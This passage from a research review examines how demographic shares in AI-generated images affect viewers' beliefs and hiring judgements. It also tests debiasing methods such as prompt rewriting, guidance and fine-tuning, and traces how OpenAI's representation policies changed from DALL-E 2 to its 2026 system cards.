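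Other complaints were unrelated to demographic shares. A Venezuelan woman viewed 50 pictures of women from Venezuela, but eight were black squares because the model's filter had blocked them as unsuitable. She found some of the others sexualised and was "too mad to talk". A non-binary interviewee described the people in the model's images of non-binary people as "women-lite". Because the prompts had specified gender, these sets of images could have passed an audit of gender shares.

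Ghosh and colleagues don't claim that their 14 interviewees represent their countries or genders, and the model they used in late 2023 is now old. The interviews can't show how common such reactions are, but they do show reactions that an average rating can hide. If 99 users find a set of pictures slightly more fitting and one finds it degrading, the average may still go up.

### What pictures do to beliefs about numbers

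The case for demographic accuracy depends on whether pictures of invented people change beliefs about real ones. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested this in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, using pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. US participants saw six pictures of people in a job and then estimated what share of the people who do that job are men or are White. Other participants gave estimates without seeing any pictures.

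For accountants, mathematicians and tailors, one set showed six men and another showed three men and three women. Compared with participants who saw no pictures, those who saw the all-male set gave higher estimates of the share of men, and those who saw the balanced set gave lower estimates. For chefs, dietitians and journalists, a set with one person from each of six racial groups lowered estimates of the White share. A set of six White people made no significant difference.

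The researchers also tested beliefs about details that demographic audits usually miss. When asked for Middle Eastern men, the model showed almost all of them with beards. Participants who saw six bearded men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards, while those who saw more varied pictures gave lower estimates. Pictures of women with and without head coverings had similar effects.

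AlDahoul and colleagues describe lower estimates as reduced bias, but a lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate. If the true White share is above the 17% shown in a set with one White person in six, people whose estimates move towards 17% could underestimate the number of White workers. To find out whether the pictures made participants more or less accurate, the researchers would have had to compare the estimates with real shares.

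Some participants were also told that an AI had made the pictures, and others that an artist had. Participants' estimates moved even though neither label presents the pictures as photographs of real workers, and there was no significant difference between the labels. This is evidence against the idea that a corrective picture could weaken a stereotype without changing beliefs about numbers, and equally against the idea that stereotyped pictures are harmless because viewers know they are fiction.

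The design may have made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary life. In the job experiments, participants recorded each person's apparent race and gender just before giving their estimates, which drew attention to the mix of race and gender. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) reports three similar survey experiments, with 1,800 participants, on how stereotypical and counter-stereotypical depictions in popular media affect perceptions of minorities.

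#### Brief glimpses

People can also pick up an association from pictures they barely look at. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers. White men appeared in 85% of the results, although more than half of financial managers in the United States are women.

The participants looked at six real faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the AI pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and did the task again. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead chose him 28.4% of the time before and 27.3% afterward. Relative to that group, the AI pictures increased how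 often participants chose White men by about 7 percentage points, and a follow-up experiment replicated the finding.

This figure is a change in how often people picked a face, while Kay and colleagues' 7% is a weight in a formula, so the resemblance is a coincidence.

#### Pictures compared with text

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked participants to search Google, and 423 completed the task. One group searched for images of occupations, another for text descriptions of occupations in Google News, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

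The group that searched for images gave ratings 0.06 further from neutral, on average, than the other two groups did. This average effect is small, but the effect was much larger for some jobs. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after looking at images. Searching for text made no detectable difference compared with searching for apples.

Part of the reason is that a news article can describe a doctor's work without mentioning gender, whereas a photograph of a doctor usually suggests one. Even among descriptions that indicated a gender, though, images were linked to stronger associations (0.41) than text (0.35). Unlike most news text, stories by language models usually give their characters a gender, so the weak effect of news doesn't show that an AI story about a chief executive leaves beliefs unchanged.

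Guilbeault and colleagues also tested for lasting effects by measuring how quickly people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days later, the image group still showed a stronger link than the control group. The researchers treat this result as suggestive because psychologists dispute the reliability of such tests and because the scores were less stable across the team's studies than the direct ratings were. The image and text groups did not differ significantly.

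### From beliefs to hiring

A mistaken estimate does more damage if it affects how people treat each other. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested for such an effect using jobs that most Americans know nothing about, such as "peruker" (a wig maker) and "lapidary" (a gem cutter). Their 130 US participants saw search results for each job with either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of men and women.

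Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to assume that people in these jobs were men. Afterwards, they named a woman as the more likely worker 31% of the time if the pictures were mostly of men and 58% if the pictures were balanced. They then chose between a male and a female applicant for each job. The reported statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39% of the time after the mostly male pictures and 64% after the balanced ones.

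These effects are far larger than the one Kay and colleagues measured, probably because participants had almost no other information. A person who has never heard of a peruker has to rely almost entirely on the pictures, whereas someone who has met many nurses won't learn much about nursing from eight pictures. Generated pictures may therefore matter most for jobs and groups that viewers rarely encounter, and for children, who have had less time to form beliefs, although none of these experiments tested children.

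The effect also works in the other direction. In a follow-up with 137 people, Vlasceanu and Amodio used pictures that were 70% women, and participants came to see women as typical of the job and likely to be hired. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, a simulated AI suggested character traits for strangers' faces, and the suggestions could strengthen people's gender stereotypes or reverse them. A corrective target can therefore change hypothetical hiring decisions. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's balanced condition, the target also produced a preference for women, which some employers and courts would regard as a new bias.

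Age, like gender, has consequences for hiring. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that women look younger than men across more than a million online images, although the US census shows no systematic age gap in the workforce. They then ran an experiment with 459 people, half of whom searched for images of occupations while the rest searched for unrelated images.

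Walsh reports in a University of California article that participants who found a picture of a woman in a job estimated a lower average age for that job than the control group did, while those who found a picture of a man estimated a higher one. Participants also recommended a lower ideal hiring age for jobs they saw as female and a higher one for jobs they saw as male. Wei and colleagues' audit found that most image models produce far too many young adults, so a model that shows a balanced number of women could still lead people to expect those women to be young.

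### How outputs and beliefs could feed each other

People judge pictures partly by what they believe about the world, and pictures change those beliefs. If developers also train models on people's ratings, the models' pictures could shape the beliefs that users rely on to judge later ones. A high rating would then show that a model fits its users' expectations, but not whether those expectations are right.

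A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose people believe that 20% of chief executives are women, and each round of pictures moves their belief 7% of the way towards the share they see:

new belief = 0.93 × old belief + 0.07 × share shown

The 7% comes from Kay and colleagues' estimate of the weight people give to pictures. The assumption that the effect lasts and builds up from round to round is only for illustration.

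| Share of women the model shows | Belief after 1 round | Belief after 10 rounds | Belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever people currently believe | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Occupational target, 33% | 21% | 27% | 33% |
| Equal shares, 50% | 22% | 35% | 50% |
| The lowest share in AP-Bench, 77% | 24% | 49% | 77% |

If the model always matched people's beliefs, users would be satisfied but would keep believing that 20% of chief executives are women, when the true figure is 33%. The occupational target slowly corrects this mistake. Equal shares correct it faster, but by the eighth round people overestimate the share of women.

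The outcome changes if developers follow what people call appropriate instead of what they believe is true. If Richter and colleagues' participants kept wanting 14 percentage points more women than they believed held the job, a model that matched their preferences would raise their estimate of women's share by about one point per round and pass the true figure in the fourteenth round. People might want a smaller correction once they believed that more women held the job.

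The calculation also shows how Kay and colleagues' hope for balanced results could come true. At first, an equal split is 16 points above the 34% women that people find appropriate. After about 11 rounds, people believe that 36% of chief executives are women, so the share they find appropriate, which is 14 points higher, reaches 50%. They no longer complain about quality, but they now overestimate women's share by 3 points.

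Real people also get their beliefs from sources such as colleagues, news reports and official statistics, which can pull them back towards the truth. The effect of a picture may also fade before they see the next one. Kay and colleagues measured the effect within minutes, and Glickman and Sharot say that nobody knows how long the effect they found lasts. The calculation therefore predicts which way each policy would move beliefs, but not how quickly.

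#### Evidence for a loop

Glickman and Sharot came closest to observing a feedback loop, though with facial expressions instead of demographics. They showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers labeled groups "sad" 65% of the time.

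New participants then did the task, seeing the classifier's answer after giving each of their own. Their rate of "sad" answers rose from 50% beforehand to an average of 56%, reaching 61% by the end. The rate did not rise this way when participants saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's. The classifier had therefore amplified a small human error and passed it on to people who didn't originally share it.

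The classifier exaggerated the error because the training answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it learned to output "sad" every time. If the answers are random, always choosing the more common one gives the most accurate predictions. A generative model that samples from a distribution doesn't have to exaggerate like this, although training on ratings can push it in the same direction.

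People also learned more from the classifier when they knew it was an AI than when they thought it was a person. AlDahoul and colleagues found no effect of an AI label, but the pictures in their study weren't presented as answers to a question. Participants may trust a machine's judgement on a task with a right answer without treating its pictures as more informative than an artist's.

A feedback loop can also make people more accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judged the movement of dots on a screen, and their own judgements improved after they worked with an accurate algorithm. A model that matched the real workforce might similarly improve users' demographic beliefs, unless poor user ratings led its developer to change it.

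None of these experiments tested the full feedback loop, in which people's beliefs affect how they rate demographic pictures, their ratings are used to retrain a model, and the retrained model's pictures affect people's beliefs. Richter and colleagues call for research on such feedback.

The loop may also pass through the labour market. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's data from 52 countries, a Google image search for "person" returned more men in countries with greater gender inequality. This correlation can't show that the pictures cause the inequality, but the hiring experiments suggest one way they could contribute. If employers choose people who look like those in the pictures they have seen, the demographics of the occupation will move towards those in the pictures. A target updated every year to match the workforce would then partly reflect the effects of the model's own earlier outputs.

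## Tests of methods that change who is depicted

Most tests of methods for meeting a chosen fairness target concern text-to-image models. Developers can edit the prompt before it reaches the model, steer image generation, or retrain the model. All three methods can shift the output distribution substantially, but it is harder to do so without changing facts the prompt already determines or making the pictures worse for users.

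### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest method adds words to the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Suppose 10% of a model's pictures of chief executives show women and the developer wants 33%. If software adds "female" to a random quarter of the prompts, about 33% of the pictures will show women, provided the model follows the added word. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) similarly produces variants of a prompt in proportions that match a target the user declares. Rewriting prompts can serve demographic accuracy or social desirability, depending on the proportions. It also works on commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

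A looser version adds a general request for diversity and lets the image model interpret it. The developer then has little control over each group's share of the images, and the request may override something the user wanted.

Many newer systems use a language model to interpret the user's prompt, guided by the developer's standing instructions, called a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examines how these instructions shape demographic bias and proposes a method, FairPro, that reduced bias in two such systems, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. For the prompt "a male art teacher", FairPro kept the teacher male and varied ethnicity, clothing and background. In *KG-FairDiff* (2026), a language model proposes a new prompt using a database of about 1,200 entries on cultures and biases, and a validator accepts the proposal only if it reduces measured bias and preserves the user's meaning.

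### Accuracy lost on historical scenes

General requests for diversity can do the most damage when the prompt has a factual answer. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this with the DoFaiR benchmark. Each of its 756 entries names a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, software retrieved Wikipedia passages about them, and GPT-4o used the passages to record which races or genders were present. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

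The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without one of two diversity instructions. One asked for people from diverse groups, and the other added that anyone could fill the role whatever their race or gender. Software then sorted the faces into seven racial groups. A picture's accuracy is the fraction of those groups whose presence or absence it shows correctly. If everyone at an event was White and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian people, it is correct for five of the seven groups, or 71%.

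| Prompt given to DALL-E 3 | Accuracy on race | Surplus racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse groups" instruction | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Anyone can fill the role" instruction | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Each instruction lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points for DALL-E 3 and by 3 to 5 points for Stable Diffusion. Among the race entries where an instruction increased the number of groups shown, accuracy fell in 64% and held steady or rose in the rest.

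DALL-E 3 was already inaccurate without an instruction, since random guesses about whether each group was present would score 50%. Errors by the software that sorted the faces may explain part of this. If it misreads 5% of faces, a picture of ten White people has a 40% chance of seeming to include another group. The same errors affect pictures made with and without an instruction, so the drop in accuracy is more trustworthy than the starting level. The results for gender are less reliable, because under one instruction the paper reports identical scores for both models on all four measures, which is probably a copying error.

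To recover the accuracy lost to the diversity instruction, Wan and colleagues had software search Wikipedia for who took part in an event, and a language model turned the findings into instructions for DALL-E 3. Accuracy rose above its original level, even with the diversity instruction still in place. Telling the language model to think step by step worked less well. It could correctly work out that only men had taken part and still plan to add women to follow the diversity instruction.

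The repair searched Wikipedia in the same way as the software that had helped create the answer key, so it could often retrieve the passages behind the correct answers. It would not have this advantage in ordinary use, and the gain would probably be smaller for events that Wikipedia covers poorly. But the result shows that a model asked for diversity can still follow the historical record if it also receives the facts.

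### Guiding the picture as it forms

Both of those image models are now old, and later tests cover newer models and a second way of steering them. Many image models work by diffusion: they start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step the model estimates the noise with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt. Guidance towards a demographic group adds another term:

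estimate used = f(no text) + w × [f(prompt) − f(no text)] + v × [f("female") − f(no text)]

Here f is the model's noise estimate, w is the strength of the prompt and v is the strength of the push towards a woman. The developer needs access to the model's internal steps. If v is too large, the push can outweigh the rest of the prompt.

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this method that chooses "male" or "female" at random with equal probability. If the pushes succeed, half the pictures show women whether the job is chief executive or pope, so the method implements an equal-shares target.

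The proposed remedy uses a language model, Llama 3, to identify which traits the prompt leaves open. Llama 3 repeatedly completes a sentence about the gender and descent of the person described, and software takes the majority answer. The system then varies only the open traits, either by guidance or by rewriting the prompt.

To test these methods, Friedrich and colleagues built DivBench, which has 20 prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "ceo", and 40 that fix one of them, such as "pope" or "samurai". They generated 100 pictures per prompt and calculated precision, which falls when a model shows groups that don't belong, and recall, which falls when it leaves out groups that should appear.

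Nearly all of the nine image models tested had high precision, but most had low recall, so their usual fault was too little variety. Adobe Firefly was the exception, with the highest recall but more depictions of groups that didn't belong. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, both methods that used Llama 3 had higher precision than random guidance and much higher recall than the unaltered model. Rewriting the prompt gave the best precision and recall.

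DivBench gives good evidence that the conflict between variety and historical fact comes mostly from methods that ignore the prompt. It gives weaker evidence about demographic accuracy in jobs, because precision and recall measure which groups appear, not how close their shares are to a target. Newer methods can still produce historically inaccurate images. *FairImagen* (2025) describes a way to reduce the excess of men and White people without retraining the model, but the method also added women to roles that only men had held historically.

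### Fewer stereotypes, more generic pictures

Rewriting prompts can also affect perceived quality. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used 100 short prompts naming a nationality, a job or an adjective, such as "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core each made four pictures per prompt. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes, and the same models made new pictures.

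The researchers scored the pictures with a checklist of possible negative stereotypes, covering gender and race but also clothing, objects, background and posture. Their Social Stereotype Index is the fraction of checklist items present.

| Type of prompt | Items on checklist | Index before | Index after | Items present, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 12 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 4.3 → 1.7 |
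| Job | 9 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 3.2 → 1.0 |
| Adjective | 10 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 3.7 → 1.8 |

These are large drops, but the index gives a change of clothes the same weight as a change of gender. After rewriting, every dietitian still looked female, and the musician was still a Black man with a guitar, now on a public stage. A method can therefore cut the index by two-thirds while leaving much of the output distribution unchanged.

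GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and scored the resulting pictures. Two of the researchers checked its scoring of 90 sets of pictures and agreed with about 88% of its labels. For adjectives, they agreed with 79% of the labels for pictures from the original prompts and 93% for pictures from the rewritten ones. If the extra mistakes on the original prompts were mostly false reports of stereotypes, the index overstates the improvement.

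The new pictures were also more generic. GPT-4o made the Bangladeshi person confident, smartly dressed and urban, and the models replaced markets and villages with offices and social events. Always showing Bangladeshi people in offices would leave out rural people, much as the original pictures left out urban ones. The new pictures also often showed several people when the prompt asked for one. For "a felon", the index fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the picture no longer clearly showed a felon.

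Barve and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States about what they expected to see. Interviewees often found the stereotypical pictures closer to their expectations, even when they also said they wanted diversity. Nine of the interviewees were Black and six were Asian, so these expectations weren't limited to the majority group. But when interviewees compared original and rewritten pictures side by side, they preferred the rewritten ones in 47% of 153 comparisons and the originals in 43%, a difference well within chance. Rewriting made the pictures less like what people expected, but there is no sign that people liked them less on average.

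The interviews also suggest that a better rewrite could keep more of what makes a picture recognisable. People mostly described settings, clothes, objects and expressions. They seldom mentioned gender or ethnicity, but some assumed the person was a man. One imagined a manager as "him", and another said of a scientist that "he wears a large white coat". GPT-4o's rewrites changed many of the details people used to recognise a role but often left the person's gender and race unchanged. A picture of a woman in a white coat at a laboratory bench would keep those details and change the gender.

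#### New stereotypes from added words

Naming a demographic group in the prompt can change more than the person's appearance. In *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 3 by hand. One asked for a café owner who looked tired after a long shift. When the prompt described her as blonde, the model often showed her smiling and posing, but when it described her as Gambian or Latin American, she was unsmiling and busy with her work. When another artist added "Japanese" to a prompt for an AI researcher in an office, the image showed darkness outside, which the artist took as a reference to overwork.

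These examples come from individual artists and could partly reflect chance. But they suggest a problem for any method that meets its target by inserting "Gambian" into a set share of prompts. Even if the shares are exactly right, the added characters could be stereotyped.

#### Fairer text that misses the question

The same tension appears in text. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), 57 employees of one multinational company compared harmful or biased AI answers with versions that a small language model had rewritten. The experiment tested the removal of objectionable content and did not measure demographic shares.

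Participants chose the rewritten answer 67% of the time overall. They chose it 88% of the time when asked about fairness, 63% when asked about relevance and 51% when asked about faithfulness to the original meaning. Some preferred a less fair answer that addressed the question to a fairer one that avoided it, and one said, "If it isn't relevant, fairness doesn't help." The model might avoid a question about whether Harvard or Stanford is more prestigious, for example, by giving only safe generalities.

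Part of this loss arose because the rewriting models were small. Some of their answers contained grammatical mistakes, which participants marked down. Many participants wanted the model to change only the harmful words, which a more capable model might do well.

### Fine-tuning for the worst-represented group

A developer who can retrain an image model can fine-tune it until its ordinary outputs approach the target, instead of altering each prompt. But the target is then built into the model, so a user who wants a different target needs another model or an additional method.

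Fine-tuning needs a measure to improve, and a simple one can miss people. Suppose half of a model's chief executives are White women and the other half are Black men. Gender and race are each split evenly, but there are no Black women. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, use a measure that looks for the worst gap of this kind:

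MPR = the largest value, over all questions c in a chosen set, of |average answer for outputs − average answer for target|

Suppose the outputs are half White women and half Black men, while the target gives a quarter of the pictures to each combination of the two genders and two races. The answer to "is this a woman?" is yes for half the outputs and half the target, so this question shows no gap. The answer to "is this a White woman or a Black man?" is yes for all the outputs but only half the target, a gap of 50 percentage points, which is also the total variation distance between the two distributions. The paper scores answers to questions of this type as −1 or +1, which doubles the gap from 0.5 to 1.

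The evaluator decides how many traits a question may combine. Combining more traits reveals more hidden gaps but requires more pictures, and 27 traits can define over 7 billion groups. Jung and colleagues used pictures of chief executives to test three methods that adjust only gender. All three reduced the gender gap but did much worse once the questions also covered age and race. One did worse than the unaltered model when the questions included race.

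Their own method trains the model in repeated rounds:

1. Generate pictures and label the gender, age and race of the people in them.
2. Find the question with the largest gap.
3. Adjust the model to shrink that gap together with the gaps from recent rounds.
4. Penalise the model for making pictures that differ too much from those of the original model.

The third step uses earlier gaps because correcting only the current worst gap could make a model lose its progress on gender when it moves on to race. The fourth step is meant to protect quality.

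| Method | MPR, gender only | MPR, gender, age and race | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 1.18 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| FairDiffusion (guidance, gender only) | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| ITI-GEN (earlier method, all three traits) | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuning for MPR | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A lower MPR means less imbalance, and a higher CLIP score means a picture fits its prompt more closely. Across seven occupations, fine-tuning removed most of the measured imbalance and barely changed the CLIP score. This is the best evidence in this section that a method can greatly change who appears without ruining the pictures.

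This test's target was a set of photographs with balanced gender, age and race, so the result supports social desirability more than demographic accuracy. The same method could instead aim for census figures. Jung and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two targets with a prompt for a programmer of ENIAC, an early computer whose six programmers were all women. FairDiffusion's pictures were 0.03 from an equal gender split but 0.32 from the mix in Google's top 100 image results, which mostly showed women. Google's mix is itself an imperfect standard, since a model that showed only women would be historically accurate but would still differ from that mix.

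### Whether quality scores reflect what users see

The claim that fine-tuning kept quality intact depends on the CLIP score. The CLIP model measures how well a picture matches a text, so a picture that clearly shows a nurse can score well even if her hands are distorted. The penalty in the fourth training step also used CLIP, so the score partly measures something that training was designed to preserve. Jung and colleagues did not ask people to rate the pictures.

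Other researchers have relied on similar scores. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) had two people label the gender, ethnicity and age of the people in 1,200 pictures, but measured quality only with CLIP. *AutoDebias* (2025) used CLIP and ImageReward, a scorer trained on human ratings. Removing the part of its training that preserves the model's ordinary pictures lowered quality and raised the rate of biased pictures from 20.4% to 27.9%. By these measures, protecting quality and changing demographics can support each other.

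Human votes can disagree sharply with automatic scores. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, collected 459 comparisons from website visitors of pictures of workers made by five image models. DALL-E 3 had the best score on a standard automatic measure that compares generated pictures with real photographs, but voters ranked it last for image quality. The ratings imply that the winner, FLUX.1-dev, would win about 85% of decisive votes against it. Playground v2.5 matched English prompts best according to CLIP but came fourth of five in the votes.

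DALL-E 3 also came first when visitors voted on bias, and its pictures were closest to equal shares of gender and ethnicity. These results don't show that diversity lowered its quality, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, some of Barve and colleagues' interviewees thought that DALL-E's pictures looked "animated". The exact ratings are also uncertain, because they are based on few votes from anonymous visitors.

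#### Scores that favour certain faces

Scorers trained on human preferences can give an image a higher score because of the demographics it depicts. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality, though the tendency was stronger when they ranked by aesthetic preference.

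The researchers then edited one facial feature at a time and recorded how automatic scores changed. For four of five scorers trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score (0.49 to 0.68). Youth also raised some scores. Image models tuned to such scorers made faces younger and more feminine, and sometimes produced attractive faces when the prompt asked for unattractive ones.

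The quality score could therefore rise when a developer replaces middle-aged men with young women, even if the pictures are no better, and fall when a developer adds older people, whom Wei and colleagues found missing from most image models. CLIP also favored some faces over others. With the caption "a photo of a face", it gave higher scores to faces edited to look more male and lower scores to faces with heavy makeup or lipstick. The drop from 0.31 to 0.30 after fine-tuning could reflect worse pictures, more women or chance.

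In Roy and colleagues' tests, scorers chose stereotypical but incorrect pictures, which points to the same problem. To measure what users lose with a debiasing method, researchers need to have people rate its pictures and to separate the effect of who appears from the effect of how well the model drew them.

### What a perfect method would leave unresolved

A method that could produce any output distribution, respect every fact in the prompt and draw each person equally well would remove most of the losses on historical scenes. Those losses arose when a model applied a request for diversity even though the facts already determined who should be depicted. Such a method would also prevent images like the smiling blonde café owner who should look tired, and fairer answers that avoid the question. These are faults in the methods, and some existing methods already reduce them.

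The method would still need someone to specify which facts the image should respect. A Viking in a museum display should look historically plausible, while a player designing a Viking for a fantasy game may want the character to look like anyone at all, and both users could write the same prompt. A language model can ask what the user intends or guess from context, but it can't find out by getting better at drawing.

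Nor could a perfect method satisfy advocates of both the occupational and the equal-shares target for chief executives.

For perceived quality, Kay and colleagues' study of search results comes closest to testing a perfect method, because they adjusted for differences between individual pictures. Their results still implied lower ratings for an equal split than for the real mix. Even a perfect method would therefore probably leave some conflict between balance and perceived quality, although we can't estimate its size for today's users and models from ratings of 2013 search results.

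A perfect method could avoid even that conflict by giving each user a different mix, but it would then give up control over the other two aims. For example, users who want to see even fewer female chief executives than they believe exist would be shown that mix.

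## What developers and governments have chosen

A company that releases an image model has to fill in traits that prompts leave unspecified, even if no one has settled which target is right. Its choices are only indirect evidence of which target it favors in practice, because companies rarely publish one. Outsiders have to infer the target from a few sentences of policy, instructions that users extract from the model, and what the company measures.

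### OpenAI's changing policy

In July 2022 OpenAI changed how its image model DALL-E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that pictures of people would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". Taken literally, this makes the world's population the demographic target. The motive was closer to social desirability, since early users had complained of biased images. OpenAI judged success by what users noticed, and after the change users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

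That figure doesn't measure how closely DALL-E 2's images matched the demographics of the world population. It implies that at most one user in 12 saw diverse backgrounds before the change, but the share afterwards could have been 12% or 100%. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the world's people are White. A set of images in which half the firefighters were White would be far from that target, yet most users would probably call it diverse.

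OpenAI did not explain the technique, but some users got pictures containing words they had not typed. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, found this surprising because image models rarely produce coherent text that isn't in the prompt. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's software was adding words such as "female" to prompts, and the model sometimes drew the word as well as the person.

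Measures with no demographic purpose can also change how often a model depicts each group. OpenAI filtered graphic and explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data and found that models trained on the filtered data sometimes generated more images of men and fewer of women, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. OpenAI corrected for this, and it loosened the broadest filters for its next model partly for the same reason.

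#### DALL-E 3

By October 2023, OpenAI had stopped promising that its images would match the world's demographics. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the model's risks and safeguards, describes a deliberate choice to show groups of people as more diverse when the prompt doesn't specify who is in them. The company acknowledges that the results may not match the demographic makeup of any real culture or region.

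ChatGPT rewrote users' vague requests into detailed prompts before DALL-E 3 received them. After a trial in which most of the people in the pictures were White, young and female, OpenAI told ChatGPT to describe more varied people. Users soon extracted these instructions by asking for them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* points out that the text was the same for different accounts, which suggests that it was genuine.

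One version, quoted in the forum post *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, told ChatGPT to use all "descents" with "EQUAL probability". This is a carelessly specified equal-shares target. Its six examples are Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Since "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing, a model that treated the examples as the full list would make a third of people White and none East Asian.

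A version of the DALL-E 3 instructions quoted in The Decoder's *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder* called for choices "grounded in reality". For example, people in one occupation should not all have the same gender or race. Under that rule, women could make up 33%, 50% or 77% of chief executives. The same passage also called for diverse and inclusive scenes, and both versions included a line about prioritising quality. The three aims appeared within a few lines of each other, with no ranking among them.

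The instructions didn't always work. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* reports that 20 requests to DALL-E for "a successful person" produced pictures that fitted the stereotype of a young White man in Western business clothes. It attributes this partly to the detailed prompts that the software wrote, which were supposed to add variety but may have removed it.

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting prompts can change their meaning, introduce new biases and go against what users want. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to nonhuman things.

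The system card also includes rare figures on how much improvement OpenAI gave up. OpenAI scored several setups on how closely they followed its ideal for filling in details. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The untuned setup scored 60.8, and better instructions raised this to 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step by another language model raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, about a fifth of the way from the untuned score to the best one, citing a balance of latency, performance and user experience. It put users' convenience ahead of its own standard of representation, although the delay may have mattered more than any dislike of the pictures.

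#### GPT-4o image generation

In March 2025 OpenAI published its most detailed demographic figures in the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*. It sent prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person" to DALL-E 3 and the new GPT-4o image generator, with 20 tries per prompt.

| Prompts for one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
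| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Latino people | 1% | 5% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |

The DALL-E 3 column is hard to reconcile with the 2023 system card, in which OpenAI wrote that the model showed too many women by default. The prompts may explain the difference, since the earlier finding drew on trial users' own requests and the later test used a fixed list of short descriptions. OpenAI had also changed its instructions to ChatGPT between the two. Depending on which result it looked at, a company could conclude that it needed to add women or men.

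GPT-4o's White share was somewhat above the 57.8% of US residents who are non-Hispanic White, and about six times the world share. The overall gender figures also don't show how strongly the split varied by prompt. A split of 79% to 21% has an entropy-based evenness of 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27. It seems to have measured entropy separately for each prompt, which would mean that many of the women came from prompts that nearly always produced women.

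OpenAI wrote that its data do not suggest a single "correct" or ideal balance, and that it expected neither completely one-sided nor perfectly even results. But its key measures of progress on gender were entropy, which is highest when shares are equal, and the share of prompts with mixed results.

OpenAI also said it eventually wanted to fit pictures to each user's location, which is closer to a population target. For race, this goal can conflict with the goal of variety. In Japan, where nearly everyone is East Asian, a localised model would show almost no racial variety and score close to zero on entropy. In under three years, OpenAI's stated standard had moved from the world's population to a mix that might match no population, and then to the population around the user.

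#### The system cards of 2026

Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, gives figures on the gender, race or skin tone of the people the models show by default. Both concentrate on forbidden content, such as hateful, sexual or violent pictures. When OpenAI tested prompts designed to produce such content, one of the two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models showed users a forbidden picture 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for the previous system.

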